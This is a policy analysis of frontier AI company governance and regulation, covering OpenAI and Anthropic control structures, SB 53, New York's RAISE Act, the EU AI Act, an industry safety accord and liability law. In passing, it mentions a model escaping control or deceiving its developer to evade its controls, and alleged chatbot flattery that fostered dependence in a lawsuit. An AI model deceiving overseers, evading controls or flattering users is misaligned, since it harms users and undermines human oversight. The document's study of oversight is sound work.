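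The Hershey Trust supports a school, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for research and other charitable work. Both have more to spend when the companies they control earn more, so a controller with this kind of purpose will usually want profits too. But an AI company's mission may require its controller to stop it from selling its main product.

This difference is one of degree, since a foundation devoted to health might also want a medicine sold cheaply in poor countries, at investors' expense. Foundation-owned companies are therefore useful evidence on whether a mission can survive decades of ordinary commercial pressure, and studies of them are fairly encouraging. They are much weaker evidence on what happens when guardians order a company to give up a large part of its revenue.

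OpenAI now partly resembles these companies, because the Foundation owns shares in the business it controls. When those shares rise in value, the Foundation has more to spend on charity, so it can justify approving a launch on charitable grounds. Anthropic has separated the roles of shareholder and controller. It put about 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund, which has no ordinary votes, while the Trust that elects directors receives nothing when the shares rise.

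### A different structure for each diagnosis

On the two-camp account, the cautious side needs a veto that the commercial side cannot take away. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to having one, especially if its members do not also help run the business. The events of 2023 suggest that a veto also needs support. OpenAI's directors would have been harder to defeat if they had given the staff specific reasons and had a permanent successor ready.

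Someone who accepts the honesty account would worry more about the guardians' information than about their votes. The guardians would need their own staff, direct access to test results and the right to question employees without the chief executive present. OpenAI's overlapping boards meet these needs poorly because the Foundation has few independent sources of information, although its directors see the business at close range. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but this helps only if the notice is accurate. The honesty account also implies that leaders should not help choose the people who check on them, which counts against giving Anthropic's president a seat on the nominating committee.

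The drift account implies that control should be separated from money. Anthropic does this fully for its trustees and partly for its founders, who have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Each founder holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so the 20% they keep would still be worth about $4 billion. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, and those who did now have slightly less to lose from a delay.

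On this account, an override is dangerous if the people who hold it also hold shares. Basing votes on charitable pledges reduces the problem, but an employee who has promised her shares to a malaria charity still has good reason to want a high share price. No class of share can reduce the $895.4 billion in commitments. If Anthropic wanted its guardians to be free to stop a launch for several years, it would have had to sign smaller contracts.

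## What laws and outside checks does each account call for?

Anthropic could have signed smaller contracts, but nobody outside the company could have forced it to. Laws and outside inspectors can constrain a company whether or not its leaders agree. Each account of the disputes suggests a different way to use laws and inspectors, which can fail if the account is wrong.

| Account | What it calls for | When this would achieve little |
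|---|---|---|
| Two-camp | Authority for safety staff that managers cannot take away | The safety staff also want to launch, because a rival is about to |
| Honesty | Information that reaches directors and regulators without passing through the chief executive | Well-informed directors would make the same choice |
| Drift | Duties that investors cannot waive | Leaders lie about whether the company has met them |
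| Race | Rules that bind all rivals, with inspections | A company keeps the rules but its board is misinformed |
| Self-interest | Independent rule-making and competition policy | The danger is real, and more competition makes companies hurry |
| Present-harms critique | Liability, and a voice for the people affected | The harm is too large for anyone to pay for |

### Authority for safety staff

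If a cautious group keeps losing to a commercial one, its members need authority and protection from dismissal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) provides some of that protection. It came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

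The act bars developers of frontier models from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a risk of catastrophe to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A catastrophe is a single incident, such as a model escaping control, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

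The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but the company need not have broken any law. This addresses one complaint in the 2024 open letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff.

The act also helps employees in court. Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired in 2026 had mishandled sensitive information. If any of them held a covered job and could show that a protected report had contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to meet that standard.

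Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes SB 53's secure channel for reports and its duty to tell staff about their rights. But the act would protect few of the people who have spoken out in these disputes. Jacob Coxon probably would not have counted as a covered employee because he worked on pretraining, although another California law protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53. The act's own protection does not extend to posts on X or interviews with journalists, where most of the public warnings have appeared.

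SB 53 does not give safety teams the power to stop a launch. It requires large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a safety framework describing how they review risks before a release, but lets them choose who decides whether to release a model. A law based on the two-camp account would have to go further, perhaps by letting the head of safety block a release unless the directors overrule her in writing. Even then, she might approve a hurried launch if she expected a less careful rival to launch the following week.

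### Reports that bypass the chief executive

SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks and breaches of the act. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer accused in it, so a complaint about the chief executive can reach the board without going through the chief executive. However, the act does not expressly forbid the company from showing the accused officer the report.

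Such a channel might have carried Helen Toner's complaint that Sam Altman misinformed the board about safety processes, but not her other complaints about him.

Regulators receive some information directly. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their own. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. If a break-in like the one at Hugging Face injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, the developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

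New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that New York, like California, requires developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models' risks. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

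These rules still rely on what companies choose to tell regulators, so the honesty account also calls for outsiders who can check. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of its text. Each company promised four layers of control:

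- monitoring of its models during training and use
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluators

The fourth layer is close to what the honesty account recommends, because the directors would hear from people other than the chief executive. But the accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing. The accord also does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could keep its promise by hiring the most lenient auditor it can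 find.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised in September to admit outside evaluators, and Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with some. Illinois has adopted annual audits, and California passed further laws on AI auditors and safety in 2026. The result of any such check may depend on who chooses the auditor. Anthropic proposed in June that evaluators have no financial ties to the company and that a rating and assignment system prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

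If incentives are the cause, giving directors better information or replacing the chief executive does little. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman in 2023, might have told the directors more than Altman did, but he would have needed the same investors, staff and chips.

### Duties that investors cannot waive

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework. This makes a voluntary promise a legal duty, which shareholders cannot vote to suspend. But a company could still drop a promise from its framework, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act also penalises broken promises more readily than vague ones, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less.

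The penalties are small. They cannot exceed $1 million per violation, and at its rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic earns that much revenue in about 16 minutes. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties.

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026, Articles 92, 93 and 101 have let the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, ask its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose a fine if the developer refuses. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be almost $1 billion at the same rate of revenue.

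However, the European duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market. A model that it uses only for its own research may fall outside them, and the employees who spoke to Axios in November were worried about unreleased models. SB 53 covers internal use, but its penalties are much smaller. Neither law covers the investment and supply contracts that create the pressure, according to the drift account.

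These duties are also a weak remedy for dishonesty. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. To enforce the ban, the Attorney General has to learn that a statement was false, and most of the evidence is inside the company.

### Rules for every rival

A strict duty on one company may send its customers to competitors. Amodei argued in November that the public is put at risk if even one company retreats from its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The accord does not remove that risk, because any of the six companies can stop complying without a legal penalty.

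State laws bind competitors equally, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act limits how fast companies may develop AI. Federal law could also override state laws. The White House proposed this in March 2026, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), but Congress has not enacted the proposal.

Federal legislation has largely stalled but could move after Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go further than Amodei's proposals and ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

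A mandatory test does not necessarily delay a model's release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would evaluate models before release. The agency could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. If the deadline were 30 days and the agency needed 60, a developer could release its model on day 31, before the evaluation was finished.

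If a rule limits training, outside evaluators could check that each company complies. But even a verified pause does little if a board is misinformed. Suppose two companies stop training for three months to test their models, and evaluators confirm it. If one chief executive then tells his directors that a model passed tests it had failed, and the company releases it, the pause has only delayed the release of a dangerous model.

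### Who writes the rules?

If companies may be using safety to their own advantage, it matters who sets the standards. The six companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly and set standards themselves. In August the White House had also met the largest AI companies to discuss how to regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy that the government was not publishing the resulting rules. If they could not read the rules, they could hardly check whether they favoured larger competitors.

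Companies can also use their influence to weaken rules. A draft executive order in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review the most advanced models before release, but the order Trump signed allowed 30. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who said Trump had delayed the stricter version after objections from industry, including from David Sacks.

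Independent rule-making would at least require public drafts and officials with no stake in the companies. SB 53 takes a few steps in this direction. It reserves its heaviest duties for large developers and requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, considering advice from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. Competition authorities could also stop the leading companies from agreeing on standards that shut out others.

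If AI companies sincerely want to slow down and only competition prevents them, a strict ban on agreements between them would make matters worse. A government could avoid this by setting a delay after a public consultation, so that the companies would not have to negotiate one privately.

### Liability and a voice

The damage thresholds in SB 53 leave out most present harms. They do not cover a chatbot that encourages one teenager to harm himself, or a biased system that refuses loans to thousands of people. People harmed in these ways have to rely on other laws, including ordinary liability law.

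Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, describes two such cases in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026). In *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a Los Angeles jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube were liable for addictive designs that had harmed a teenage user. Meta's share of the damages was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* make a similar argument about a chatbot. They allege that GPT-4o's memory, humanlike manner and flattery fostered psychological dependence, and that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time in order to launch before a competitor.

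Liability could also prevent larger accidents. In the earlier invented example of a three-month delay, the company chose not to wait because it would have borne only $50 billion of the $150 billion in damage from an accident. If a court could make it pay for all the damage, the delay would save it $6 billion on average, twice what waiting would cost. But a company cannot pay more than it has, and nobody could collect damages for human extinction.

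People affected by AI have even less say in what companies build. SB 53 provides for a 14-seat consortium to design a public computing cluster, with three seats reserved for labour organisations and three for public-interest advocates such as ethicists and consumer groups. The consortium would have no authority over companies' models, and its creation depends on state funding.

### Does company law already govern AI?

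Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, wants the law to make companies pay for much more of the harm they cause. He argued for this in a 2024 lecture, published as *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025). He points to the makers of tobacco, asbestos and opioids, which paid profits to shareholders and never fully compensated the people their products had hurt. He thinks investors' demand for quick returns will push AI companies the same way, and that when rules are poorly enforced, even the most law-abiding companies start to break them.

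Strine wants companies to bear strict liability at first, so victims would not have to prove the company had been careless. Once there are reliable ways to show that an AI system is safer than human decision-making alone, a company might be able to use such evidence as a defence. If a subsidiary could not pay, its parent would have to, and if no company in the chain had enough money, the investors would be liable. He also wants rich countries to cooperate so that companies cannot escape liability by moving to a tax haven.

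These proposals address drift and the race as well as present harms, because they would impose the same costs on every company the courts can reach. Strine also proposes limits on corporate political spending, which address the self-interest account. They would ban donations to partisan committees and require a large majority of shareholders to approve any political spending.

Gadinis argues that "corporate law already is AI law", because companies make the most important decisions about training, testing and release. He identifies three limits on those decisions: a company's legal form determines who has authority over safety, directors have a duty of oversight, and a company that sells shares must not mislead investors.

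The duty of oversight requires a board to try to monitor the risks most critical to the business. Strine wrote a leading judgment on this duty, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which let a shareholder sue the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after its contaminated products killed three people. Gadinis thinks verdicts like the one against Meta will make users' safety a critical risk for AI companies too, so their directors will have to monitor it.

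Disclosure law works best against precise claims. Gadinis cites a lawsuit over General Motors' driverless cars. The judge let investors challenge the claim that no human was "in the loop", because remote operators had to step in every four to five miles, but she dismissed their challenge to the vaguer phrase "fully autonomous". A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by avoiding specific claims. It can also protect itself by disclosing many risks. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). That warning was honest, but no one can tell from it which interest will prevail.

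Strine also thinks boards matter, and he wants directors to see for themselves how their company uses AI to make money, set up a committee for its most important risks, and listen to employees' concerns. But he and Gadinis differ over how much company law can do. Shareholders usually enforce the duty of oversight by suing on the company's behalf over its losses. In the invented example, such a suit would be about the company's $50 billion loss, and the other $100 billion would matter only if another law made the company pay it. Gadinis's argument depends on this kind of outside pressure, because harm to users becomes a critical risk for the board only when a verdict like the one against Meta makes it one.

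The accounts also disagree about who should write the rules. Gadinis observes that companies write the first draft of AI law and governments later turn it into statutes. SB 53 is evidence for this, since according to its preamble the main developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Strine insists that "humans must set the rules, not corporations", and he expects companies to spend money to keep those rules weak.

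One of Gadinis's own examples shows what can go wrong when a company writes its own rules. In June 2025, OpenAI's system flagged a user who was planning gun violence. By Gadinis's account, a safety team urged the company to tell the authorities, but its leaders only deactivated the account because the case did not meet the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. In February 2026, the user carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Seven lawsuits followed, and the Canadian government introduced an online harms bill that could lead to mandatory reporting of such threats.
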